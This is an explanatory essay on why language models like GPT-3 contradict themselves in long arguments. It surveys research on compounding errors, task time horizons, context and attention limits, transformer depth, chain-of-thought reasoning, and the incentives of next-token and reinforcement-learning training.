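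Pushkin and Abbé then tried the method on two other puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, which Shojaee and colleagues had used in a well-known test of reasoning models. In Checkers Jumping, two groups of n pieces swap places along a row by sliding and jumping. Each prompt included the winning strategy, so the models only had to carry it out.

In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the error rate of OpenAI's o4-mini never exceeded 8% at any move. In Checkers Jumping, most moves had an error rate near zero, but at a few positions the model was wrong more than half the time. Voting doesn't help at those positions because most of the votes are wrong. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.2, set to think only briefly, solved the puzzle when it made each move in a separate request.

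| Pieces on each side | Moves | One answer per move | With voting | With voting and looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

The results in the voting column could not come from a constant accuracy per step. The model always solved the 224-move puzzle and nearly always solved the 288-move one, but it never solved the size in between, because that size happened to include positions it consistently got wrong.

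Average step accuracy can be misleading. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and the model always gets 99 of them right but fails at the other one 60% of the time. Its average step accuracy is 99.4%. Given that figure, the simple account predicts success in 55% of runs, and in 99% if the model takes the majority of three tries at each step. The model actually succeeds in 40% of runs, and voting reduces this to 35%.

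In the last column of the table, when answers disagreed, the program had the model predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, then counted what these predictions implied for the current move. A wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, so the model has a chance to detect the error. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models make errors at mostly different positions, which suggests that a group of different models would do better than many copies of one.

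Either method would be hard to use on an essay. In these puzzles, the position of the pieces is all the model needs to know to make the next move. The equivalent for an essay would be a list of all the writer's commitments so far and how they depend on each other. The puzzles also came with a winning strategy, whereas an essayist has to find one. And essays are probably more like Checkers Jumping than the Tower of Hanoi, since most of the argument usually depends on a few inferences.

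### Early choices

The hard steps in a task may also come early. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model answer questions by following links through a network of facts. Every network contained a path to the answer, but the model usually chose whichever link looked best at the moment, and accuracy dropped quickly as the required path got longer.

The researchers identified links that look attractive at first but lead away from the answer, and the model often chose one of these as its first step. When they forced it to start with a correct link, choosing whichever link looked best at each step did about as well as looking ahead, but every method failed after a forced bad start. Most of the difference in performance therefore came from the first link. Keeping several candidate paths open helped only a little, because the model still ranked them by how good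 they looked so far.

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning is different from planning, but they define reasoning as always taking the step with the best immediate score. A model with a long chain of thought can try a path and go back if it fails, so their conclusion may not apply to it. Their diagnosis also comes from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model. It probably describes GPT-3 better, since GPT-3 had to commit to the first sentence of an essay before writing the second.

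Evidence from stronger models supports the same conclusion, though less precisely. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 3,100 runs in which versions of GPT-5 and Claude used websites, databases, operating systems and simulated robots. As the tasks got longer, bad plans and forgotten instructions made up a growing share of the failures. If long tasks were only short tasks repeated, there would be more failures but the mix would stay the same. However, a language model classified most of the failures, and the researchers compared its labels with human ones on only 40 runs.

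### Does a model have a half-life?

METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures them by the length of task they can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. Sinha and colleagues point out that steady doubling of this horizon needs ever smaller gains in step accuracy. If H is the horizon in steps, the accuracy it requires is

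p = 2^(−1/H)

so each doubling of H roughly halves the error rate. An improvement from 98% to 99% doubles the horizon, and so does one from 99% to 99.5%.

METR's early data showed the horizon doubling about every seven months. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. It listed horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March 2026 lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its current tasks can test such models.

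The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that METR's data fit a simple model in which each AI system has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. The system has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, where minutes are those a person would need. If T is the 50% horizon, the probability of completing a task of length t is

P(success) = ½^(t/T)

This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. It implies that the horizon is 32% of T for 80% success and about a seventieth of T for 99% success. A model with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes would therefore complete tasks of about 103 minutes with 80% reliability, but would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of under five minutes.

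Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that small, independent slips cause the failures. A model that never slipped at ordinary steps could produce exactly the same curve if it always failed at certain hard steps, and these were scattered at random through METR's tasks at an average of one every few hours. Longer tasks would be more likely to contain one, so the success rate would fall with length. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to run the same task many times. If the slips were independent, the model would fail in different places and sometimes succeed, so repeated tries would help. A model stopped by hard steps would fail at the same places every time, as GPT-5.2 did in Checkers Jumping.

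METR's figures count against the idea that token-by-token generation sets a fixed limit on length. On Ord's model, the increase in time horizon from 60 to 320 minutes means the chance of failure per minute fell from about 1.2% to 0.2%. But the tasks are mainly in software, where a crash alerts the model to its mistake and gives it a chance to recover. A model gets no such alert when its essay contradicts the opening, so it has to notice the contradiction by itself. Long horizons in programming are weaker evidence that it can do this.

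## Did the models have too little memory or too little computation?

GPT-3 could contradict the opening of an essay because it no longer had access to the opening, or because it failed to work out that the new sentence conflicted with it. Its context window held 2,048 tokens, so the start of a long text eventually dropped out. It also had to produce each token after a single pass through its 96 layers, which limited how many successive inferences it could make before writing something. A short window should cause errors only after about 1,500 words, while too little computation should cause them on any question that takes many steps, even in a short text.

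### What GPT-3 still had in view

A longer memory would not have prevented GPT-3's clearest contradictions, which came long before its context window was full. The article about the Methodists contradicted itself within three sentences, and Dou and colleagues' readers marked self-contradictions in paragraphs of at most 145 tokens, or 7% of the window.

The context window does matter in longer texts, and a long enough conversation outgrows even the longer windows of later models. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual remedies: cutting the oldest part, summarising it, or keeping it in an outside store and retrieving pieces as needed. Each can lose a commitment. A summary might record that the author opposes a car ban but omit "unless buses can replace them", and the rest of the essay would then defend a stronger claim than the author made.

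Even a sentence inside the window may have little influence. GPT-3 and most later language models are transformers, a type of network that moves information between tokens by a process called attention. At each layer, the calculation for the current token gives every visible token a score. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 100% and takes in information from the tokens in those proportions. Suppose one relevant token scores higher by s than n irrelevant ones, which all score the same. Its weight is then

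weight = eˢ / (eˢ + n)

With s = 5, the relevant token gets about 60% of the weight among 100 others but only 7% among 2,000. These numbers are invented. A trained model can learn to give important tokens much higher scores, but a longer window makes this harder to learn.

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues showed in *Lost in the Middle* that how well the models of the time used information depended on where it appeared in their input. The researchers gave a model a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Models did best when it came near the beginning or the end. When it was in the middle of a large set, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than with no documents. This suggests that a model writing an essay would lose track of a concession made halfway through more easily than the opening claim. Finding a fact is easier than noticing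 that a new sentence conflicts with it, so the experiment probably understates how hard it is for a model to keep an essay consistent.

### Tasks that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found that models can use their context badly even when it is very short. They took instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school mathematics, and split each instruction into pieces. One original was roughly this: Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, so how long will it take him to have 60? In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, then adds at most one fact per turn.

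A model given every detail except the melting might answer three hours. The right answer is five, because eight snowballs melt every hour, leaving a net gain of 12. Once the user mentions the melting, the model has to discard its first answer and recalculate.

The 15 models scored 90% on average when they got the whole instruction at once and 65% when they got it in pieces. The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 39%, which is more than these two figures imply. All the models got worse, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose context window is about 500 times as long as GPT-3's, and the drop appeared even in conversations of only two turns. Wrong guesses carried no direct penalty, since a conversation continued until the model gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to add.

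Laban and colleagues simulated more than 200,000 conversations and compared each model's best attempts at a task with its worst. The best attempts were only slightly worse than when the model got the full instruction at once, but the gap between best and worst was much larger. This suggests that the models could usually do the tasks but often failed to. They tended to guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early, and keep relying on it after new facts had made it wrong.

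GPT-3 dropped commitments it should have kept or openly withdrawn, while these models kept answers they should have withdrawn. In Krabbe's terms, both failed at retraction. Both mistakes occurred while the earlier claim was still in the context window, so a longer window would not have prevented them.

The experiment may make the models look worse than they are, because nobody told them that more information was coming. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss to a mismatch between what the user means and what the model takes the user to mean, and they report that a method for correcting this mismatch greatly reduces the loss. This is a good explanation for why the models answer too soon, but it is less convincing for the later turns, since a user who mentions that snowballs melt presumably wants the answer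 to take that into account.

### How much can one pass compute?

Within a single pass, information only moves up through the layers. Layer 20 can use layer 19's results for the current token and earlier ones, but layer 10 can't use layer 20's results. To make those results available to lower layers, the model has to write them out as tokens, which the next pass takes as input. So when each inference in a chain depends on the previous one, the model must either complete the chain within its layers or write out intermediate steps.

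*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved a limit on what a transformer can compute if it answers as soon as it has read its input. The paper compared the transformer with a circuit of threshold gates, which count how many of their inputs are on and compare the count with a fixed number. As the input gets longer, the circuit may use more gates side by side, but its depth, the longest path from input to output, stays the same. Such circuits can reproduce everything the transformer computes, provided its numbers have realistic precision, meaning that their number of digits grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. The transformer therefore can't solve any problem that these circuits can't solve.

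One problem they probably can't solve resembles checking an argument. The problem is to decide whether a list of facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C" can all be true together. The argument about cars includes two such rules: if the buses are full and the depot has no room, buses cannot replace cars, and if buses cannot replace cars, the city should not ban them. A program can solve such problems by drawing one conclusion after another until it reaches a contradiction or has no more rules to apply. Merrill and Sabharwal's result implies that a transformer can't always solve them in one pass, provided that some problems with an efficient step-by-step solution have no shallow parallel one. Most computer scientists believe this conjecture, but nobody has proved it.

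The result applies only to inputs that are long enough, and it rules out only perfect accuracy, so a transformer might still handle every list of a hundred rules. The proof also doesn't cover a model that takes its own earlier output as input, as GPT-3 does each time it adds a token to an essay.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows how long a computation needs to be for tasks where something changes with every word and the model has to report its final state. Suppose an object is rotated many times and the model has to say which way it ends up facing. The obvious method is to apply the rotations one at a time. A faster method is to combine neighbouring rotations in pairs, all at once, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one rotation is left. A thousand rotations then take ten rounds, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

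A transformer can carry out each round in a few layers. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for inputs of up to 107 symbols and 80 layers for up to 440,000, so each doubling of the length requires four more layers. A 32-layer transformer can also determine whether two points in a network of up to 128 points are connected, which is much like checking whether one claim leads to another through a series of "if–then" links. A 1,500-word essay has about 80 sentences and GPT-3 has 96 layers, so depth alone should not have stopped it from following the links in such an essay. But the calculation assumes that the links are given explicitly, whereas GPT-3 would have to extract them from prose.

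These results also describe the best possible parameters, which training may not find. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on the rotation problem, using an object with 60 orientations. Without written steps, models with two layers could keep track of about 8 rotations, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. So depth limited them much as the theory predicts. However, training found only part of the solution to a related puzzle that a shallow circuit can solve perfectly, and the models got only a quarter of the long problems right.

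It takes very few steps to see that the Methodist conservatives can't be both the group that leaves and the group that others leave, so this contradiction doesn't look like a problem of depth. The bound matters more for a long deduction, or for a consequence that follows only from combining premises from several parts of a text.

### One question, two routes

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses the two-step question "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" to explain the difference between reasoning inside the model's layers (latent reasoning) and reasoning that the model writes out.

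Suppose first that the model must answer at once. One layer has to get from "the performer of 'Imagine'" to John Lennon, and a later layer has to get from Lennon to Yoko Ono. There is evidence that a transformer stores each fact in a few neighbouring layers. If the fact about "Imagine" is in layer 10 and the fact about Lennon's marriage is in layer 20, the model can answer in one pass. If they are the other way round, the model doesn't get to Lennon until layer 20, after the layer that could have supplied Ono has run.

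If the model can write before it answers, it can write "The performer of 'Imagine' is John Lennon", and Lennon's name is then part of the input on the next pass. That pass goes through all the layers again, so the model can find Ono as easily in layer 10 as in layer 20, and it no longer matters which fact is stored in the earlier layer.

### What writing the steps adds

The same trick works for much longer problems. To follow a thousand rotations, a model can write down the object's orientation after each one. Each pass then only has to read the last orientation and the next rotation, and write the new orientation. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) used this idea in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* to work out how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of tokens it may write before answering. In the table, n is the length of the input, and the limits in the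 first two rows again rest on unproved conjectures.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that shallow circuits can solve |
| About log n (10 for an input of 1,000) | Slightly more at best |
| About n | Any task of tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the rotations |
| About n² | Also whether a chain of one-way links leads from one point to another |
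| Any fixed power of n | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of n |

The first row still holds. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results put transformers without written steps in the same shallow class. The lower rows, like the calculation about 32 and 80 layers, show only that suitable parameters exist. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their proofs don't show that a model can learn to use written steps well.

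Experiments from the same period showed that existing models could use them to some extent. In 2021, Maxwell Nye and colleagues had models write intermediate results, such as the digits and carries of a long addition, into what they called a scratchpad. The models did better than when they had to give the result immediately. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues got a similar effect without further training by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, each with its reasoning written out, so that the model imitated the format. They called this chain-of-thought prompting. It raised the accuracy of a 2022 version of GPT-3 from about 16% to about 47% on GSM8K, the collection of school problems that includes the snowball question.

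In the snowball question, for example, the model has to convert 2 every 15 minutes into 8 an hour, subtract 8 from 20 and divide 60 by 12. If it must answer immediately, it has to do all three calculations before the first token, but if it can write them out, each takes a separate pass and the numbers stay in its context.

Written steps might also help simply because they give the model more passes, whatever the words are. He and colleagues tested this on reasoning models with public parameters. They let a model finish its chain of thought, then replaced the chain with meaningless filler and made the model answer at once. Four models lost between 52 and 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The largest, Qwen3-32B, lost 82 points on the 2024 problems from AIME, a harder American competition. So the models needed the words in their chains, not only the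 extra passes.

The test itself may have caused some of this loss. These models had learned to think at length before answering, and a model trained to answer directly might do better than they did without a chain. The chains also usually contain the answer by the end, so a model that reads one may only be copying it. This would explain why shuffling the sentences of a chain hardly affected accuracy. The order may still have mattered while the model was writing the chain, because later steps could have depended on earlier ones.

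He and colleagues also gave the rotation problem to Qwen3-32B in words, with a table of what every rotation does. With a full chain of thought, it got 62% right for four rotations and 29% for eight. Without one, it never got more than 3% right, even for four. They present this as what their theory predicts, but their theory is about long inputs. Their own eight-layer models had kept track of over a hundred rotations, so a lack of layers doesn't explain why a much larger model failed at four. Qwen3-32B had probably never learned to follow such a table without writing out the steps, and it was unreliable even when it wrote them out.

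### Facts that models learned separately

It is difficult to tell how much latent reasoning a model can do by asking it about real facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might say the United States without working out the year, because her name and that country often appear in the same texts. Yang and colleagues therefore left out questions where the model could have seen the subject and the answer together.

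Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing people. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a town called Showing. They trained four models on many wordings of such facts, keeping each couple's two facts in separate documents, and then asked questions such as where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the 693 couples, the training data also included this two-step question with its answer, so the models could learn from examples of combining the facts. They tested the models on the other 243 couples.

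All four models, including GPT-4o, learned the single facts and did well on the two-step questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer at once, they did no better than chance. Facts stored in the wrong layers can't be the whole explanation. If the facts were stored in random order, the order would be right for about half the questions, and the models should have answered those correctly. Even when the researchers trained one model's lower layers on the marriages and its higher layers on the birthplaces, it still scored at chance.

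Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model's internal representation of Hay may differ between the two facts. From "Russ is married to Hay", the model learns to produce her name as an output. From "Hay was born in Showing", it learns to respond to her name as an input. The result of the first step then wouldn't trigger the second. Writing the name down solves this because the model then reads it as an input. This is speculation, but it would make the failure closely related to the reversal curse, in which a model also learns a fact in a form that works in only one direction.

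The models did better in two other situations. One model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, could sometimes combine two facts without writing out the intermediate steps when both were in the prompt or had appeared in the same training document. It could also sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. After learning that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, it could name Scala's real creator when asked who created her favourite language. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly. No text could have linked the woman to the answer, so the model must have combined the facts internally. But it got the invented facts right more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, so it should have scored about 64% if combining them had added no errors. Most of its failures therefore came from combining the facts, as in the compositionality gap.

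*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Models that know two facts combine them reliably when the second step resembles their training data, but fail when it doesn't. The paper suggests building models that run the same layers several times, so that a fact stored in an early layer becomes available again on the next loop. A proof by Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) gives this idea some theoretical support. It shows that a looped transformer can follow the rotations if the number of loops grows with the logarithm of the input length, whereas a written chain has to grow faster.

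Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it out. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reported around the start of 2026 that recent models could answer many two-step questions about real facts, and some three-step ones, when they had to answer immediately. So at least some transformers can combine facts internally, but three steps is very few compared with the pages of reasoning that the same models can write.

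An essay is an easier case than the invented couples in one way, because once the writer has stated two premises, both are in the context window. Latent reasoning matters more for what the writer leaves out. A model may have learned from one document that a town's buses run on a single narrow road and from another that the road floods every winter, yet write ten pages on the town's transport without connecting the two facts.

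### Answering before thinking

The gain from 16% to 47% on school problems came from changing the prompt, not the model's parameters. So some of what looked like an inability to reason in GPT-3 came from making it answer immediately.

It is harder to say how far this applies to essays, because each sentence of an essay can already serve as a step towards later ones. But essay writers usually state their position in the title or the first paragraph, so GPT-3 had to commit to a side before it had written down any reasons. If the reasons it then produced supported the other side, it could either defend its stated position badly or switch. Writing notes before the first sentence would remove this problem, and reasoning models do write such notes. How much the notes help with an argument about buses is less certain. Balesni and colleagues cite evidence that written steps help mainly with mathematical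 and symbolic problems, and weighing the shopkeepers' trade against the children's lungs involves no calculation that an essayist could write out.

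## Does training on next-word prediction neglect the argument?

GPT-3's training objective weighted every token equally, so predicting "the" counted as much as predicting the word that decides which side an essay takes. Brown and colleagues listed this among the model's limitations. They expected that making such models larger would eventually stop helping, and suggested learning the objective from people or adding reinforcement learning. If they were right, GPT-3 may have had enough memory and layers to follow an argument, but its training hardly required it to.

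### What it costs to lose an argument

Training measures the model's error as a loss. For each token,

loss = −ln P(actual token)

where P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is called a nat. A model that was certain of the right token has a loss of 0, one that gave it 50% has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, and one that gave it 1% has a loss of 4.6 nats. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over all tokens.

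Suppose an essay has 1,000 tokens and the model's average loss on it is 2 nats. That figure is an illustration, but a realistic one. Wang, Durmus and colleagues (2022), in *Language Modeling via Stochastic Processes*, trained GPT-2 further on recipes, conversations, how-to guides and encyclopedia articles, and their results work out at between 1.5 and 2.7 nats per token. Now suppose that five of the 1,000 tokens depend on the position the essay has taken, like "not" in "The city should therefore not". A model that has followed the essay predicts them with near certainty. A model that has lost track guesses between two options at even odds, which costs it

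5 × ln 2 ≈ 3.5 nats, or 0.0035 nats per token

This is less than 0.2% of the total loss of 2,000 nats. The model could offset it by raising the probability of every actual token by about a third of one percent, for example from 13.53% to 13.58%, and slightly better spelling or grammar might be enough to make up the difference.

Failing to follow the argument does far more damage when the model writes its own essay. If the model guesses which of two sides the essay is on at five points, it has a one in 32 chance of guessing right every time. Nearly every essay it writes will therefore contradict itself, even though its average loss can be almost as low as that of a model that follows the argument.

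Training on next-word prediction penalizes a model only slightly for losing track of the argument. But if just 1% of GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens came from argued texts, and five in every thousand of those depended on the author's position, GPT-3 was trained on 15 million such tokens. They also make up a larger share of the avoidable loss as the model gets better at predicting the other tokens. Some loss is unavoidable, since even a perfect reader can't foresee whether an author will write "big" or "large". Suppose that in a thousand-token essay the unavoidable loss is 1.5 nats per token and the avoidable loss totals 500 nats, of which the five position-dependent tokens account for 0.7%. If the model cuts the avoidable loss to 20 nats without improving on those five, they account for 17% of it.

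On this account, a model should learn grammar and local coherence first and how an argument develops much later. That fits Dou and colleagues' finding that GPT-3 wrote sentences that made more sense than GPT-2's but was no better at staying on the subject.

### Many authors with different opinions

Even a model that followed every argument in its training text wouldn't get a position of its own from that text, because the people who wrote it disagree with each other. In the collection by Zimmermann and colleagues, Amanda Askell traced GPT-3's lack of stable beliefs to this mixture of authors.

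In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) used a toy experiment to show what a model can learn from such a mixture. The training text was an imaginary encyclopedia with three kinds of author. The first kind believes one set of statements, the second believes another, and the third believes both, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with each kind of author equally likely, and trained a small network to predict them without telling it who had written what.

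The network learned to distinguish the three kinds of author. Of the articles it then wrote, 31% fitted the first kind, 33% fitted the second and 36% fitted only the third. A simple classifier using the network's internal state at the fifth token correctly identified the kind of author being imitated 98% of the time. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for the first kind of author, 89% of the output fitted that kind.

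So a model trained on texts that disagree with each other can still write consistent articles, as long as each text is itself consistent. Andreas thinks most web documents roughly are. But about a third of the network's articles mixed the two sets of beliefs, because a third of the authors in its training data did, and predicting those authors well meant reproducing their inconsistency.

Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment with real text, in which researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. One unit in the network came to track whether a review was favourable, and its value predicted this for film reviews with 92% accuracy. By fixing that value, the researchers could make the network write praise or complaints. A review is rather like a short essay that takes a position, so next-word prediction can teach a model to keep track of at least a simple position.

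GPT-3 could contradict itself within a single text. When Andreas gave a 2022 version the sentence "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died", it continued that she had always made it for the narrator as a child. No sensible author could believe both statements. Andreas attributes such lapses to the model's failure to infer what the author believes. Training on text by many authors therefore explains why GPT-3 expressed different positions in different texts much better than it explains contradictions within one text.

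A game of 20 questions illustrates another version of the idea. When a person asks a chatbot to think of an object for them to guess, the chatbot picks one only at the end, according to *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). That object fits its earlier answers, but on another try it may name a different one that fits them equally well. The paper describes the model as keeping many possible characters "in superposition", without ever settling on one. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) likewise warns against thinking of a chatbot as playing a single character fixed at the start of the conversation.

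An essay title such as "Cars in the city centre" also leaves both sides open, and a random draw in the first paragraph may decide which side the essay takes. People, too, sometimes find out what they think by writing. The essay goes wrong only if later sentences ignore what the earlier ones have settled. Similarly, the chatbot's answers can all be true of the object it finally names, even though it hadn't chosen one at the start.

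### Learning to continue without learning to plan

In his argument about compounding errors, LeCun assumes that the model has learned to predict the next token with only occasional mistakes. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that on some tasks training never produces such a model.

One criticism of next-word prediction concerns what the model sees during training. It predicts each token from the author's earlier tokens rather than from its own output, a method called teacher forcing. When it learns to predict the reasons in an essay, for example, it has already seen the thesis. It can get good at finding reasons to fit a given thesis without learning how an author decides which thesis the reasons support.

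Bachmann and Nagarajan tested this with a puzzle that amounts to reading a star-shaped map. Several roads lead out from a central town, and each passes through a few more towns. The prompt lists the links between neighbouring towns in random order and names the centre and a destination at the end of one road. The model has to write out the route from the centre to the destination. An easy way to find the route is to trace the road back from the destination and then reverse it, because every town on a road has only one neighbour nearer the centre.

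Teacher forcing makes this solution hard to learn. Once the model is given the first town on the correct road, it can find each later town by looking up the next link, without using the destination. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. Only the first town requires looking ahead, so the model has to learn the whole backward search from that one token. If the search has l steps and k possible operations at each step, there are kˡ combinations, or 100,000 for five steps and ten operations. Training gives no signal that a combination with only one wrong step is nearly right.

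The researchers trained GPT-2, a smaller transformer and Mamba, which is not a transformer, on 200,000 such maps. All three could learn the training examples perfectly. On new maps of the same shape, their success rate was about what a model would get by choosing the first town at random, which is 50% with two roads and 20% with five. When the researchers supplied a wrong first town, the models nearly always followed the wrong road to its end.

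Two changes to the training support this explanation. When the models learned to write the route backwards from the destination, even those trained from scratch could solve the puzzle. When the researchers instead hid the earlier towns on the route during training, the cheat became impossible. The models then failed on most maps, but they learned to plan the route on some of the easier ones. The models could therefore represent the solution, but ordinary training failed to find it.

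On new maps, the first town was practically the only thing the models still got wrong, and further training on the same examples didn't help. A token can therefore be too hard to learn even when it accounts for nearly all the remaining error, which weakens the hope that a model will learn to follow arguments once easier errors have disappeared.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same thing happens with stories. In a novel that opens with a conflict, then gives the backstory that will resolve it, the author needs the backstory in mind before writing the first page. A model that is given both the conflict and the backstory can learn to write the resolution, but may never learn to plan the backstory. It would then invent conflicts at random and force contrived endings on them. They concede that this is hard to test. Applying it to essays is just as speculative, because an essay usually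 contains many hints of where it is going, whereas the puzzle puts all the planning into one token. Bachmann and Nagarajan also cite proofs that some hard tasks become learnable when the intermediate steps come first in the training text, as they do in many authors' writing.

Wang and colleagues tried to supply the missing plan. Their system, Time Control, represents each sentence as a point in an abstract space. They compare text without a goal to a random walk and text with a goal to a random walk that must end at a given point, known as a Brownian bridge. After t of T steps, the average position on such a path is

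(1 − t/T) × start + (t/T) × end

and the uncertainty is greatest in the middle. The system learns to place the sentences of a document along a path of this kind. To write a new text, it draws a path between a start and an end, and a version of GPT-2 writes sentences to match the points on it.

Wang and colleagues first reported that Time Control kept the parts of a text in better order and closer to their usual length. They later discovered that their code had not used the path when writing, and published corrected results that compare the path with a version that repeats the starting point. In one test, the models had to continue conversations about finding a restaurant beyond their natural end. The length of the speakers' turns differed from the usual by 82% with ordinary GPT-2, 22% to 42% with the path and 9% to 16% with the repeated starting point. No method was consistently better at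 keeping the parts in order. So something in Time Control helped with length, but having a destination apparently didn't. Both measures also concern the format of a text, and an essay can have sections of the right length in the right order and still argue for both sides.

### A preference for common text

A model trained to predict text may also prefer common answers to correct ones. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) derived this prediction from the training task. They gave GPT-4 tasks with a single correct answer, so it shouldn't matter how common the answer or the task is.

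| Task | Accuracy in the common case | Accuracy in the rare case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | 51% (the answer is a likely sentence) | 13% (the answer is an unlikely string of words) |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% (likely sentence) | 53% (unlikely string) |
| Translate into Pig Latin, a children's code | 42% (usual version of the code) | 23% (rare version) |

In one example, GPT-4 had to decode a sentence written in a cipher that moved every letter 12 places along the alphabet. The sentence was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It decoded the same sentence correctly when the cipher moved the letters 13 places, a version more than 100 times as common on the internet.

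The rules of probability suggest how this could affect an argument. Let A and B be two conclusions an essay might reach. Then

P(A | essay) / P(B | essay) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(essay | A) / P(essay | B)]

The first factor on the right is how common the two conclusions are in general, and the second is how well each fits this essay. If the model follows the argument perfectly, the second factor outweighs the first. But a model that follows the argument only roughly might estimate that the essay fits the unusual conclusion A ten times as well as B. If B is 20 times as common in the training text, the model will still give B twice the probability of A.

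GPT-3's story about a man named Sally, whom it turned into a woman, fits this pattern. The reversals Shannon Vallor complained about fit it less well, because a preference for common views should pull an essay in one direction. McCoy and colleagues tested models on ciphers and word lists rather than essays, so we can't infer from their results how often this preference spoils an argument.

### What perfect prediction would require

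The main defence of next-word prediction is that nobody could do it perfectly without following the argument. To predict the word "not" with confidence on the last page of an essay about cars, a reader has to know what the author claimed about buses on the first page and whether the author has since withdrawn it. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone believes rutabagas are sentient, so the model can't just recall the usual continuation. It has to work out what else a person who does would believe. David Chalmers similarly wrote of GPT-3 that its training is mindless, but that doing the task really well takes some of the capacities of general intelligence.

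Bachmann and Nagarajan state the mathematical side of this defence. The probability of any text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, so for any group of writers, however careful, some next-token predictor writes exactly as they do. Producing one token at a time therefore doesn't, in principle, limit what a model can write.

However, this defence assumes a perfect predictor. GPT-3 was far from perfect, and the essay with five decisive tokens suggests that a model can come very close to the best possible loss and still fail to follow the argument. Training may also never find a predictor that exists in principle, as the map puzzle illustrates. Even a perfect predictor would reproduce bad arguments as faithfully as good ones, because people write both. The defence refutes the claim that predicting words can never require reasoning, but it doesn't show that GPT-3's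 training required much of it.

### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning changes what counts as success. In the simplest version, the model makes several attempts at a problem, each with a chain of thought and a final answer. A program checks each answer against the known solution or, if the answer is code, tests it. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in attempts that did better than average and lowers the probability of those in the other attempts.

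This means that losing track of an argument greatly reduces the reward. Suppose a mathematical problem has five points where the model must respect something it established earlier, and any mistake leads to a wrong answer. A model that guesses at each point with even odds succeeds in one attempt out of 32. Learning to get all five right would raise its reward from about 3% of the maximum to 100%, while the same improvement in the essay lowered the next-token loss by less than 0.2%. The model also learns from its own attempts, including those that begin badly. In the map puzzle, a route with the wrong first town would earn nothing, even if the rest of the route followed from it.

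OpenAI released the first well-known model of this kind, o1, in September 2024 but kept the details of its training secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for training DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Most leading models now have some such training, which generally comes after next-token prediction rather than replacing it.

That history still affected o1's answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of o1 some of the same tasks as GPT-4. On the cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It did almost as well with unlikely answers as GPT-4 had done with likely ones, but the gap between its accuracy on likely and unlikely answers was as wide as GPT-4's. It also tended to write longer chains of thought when the answer was unlikely.

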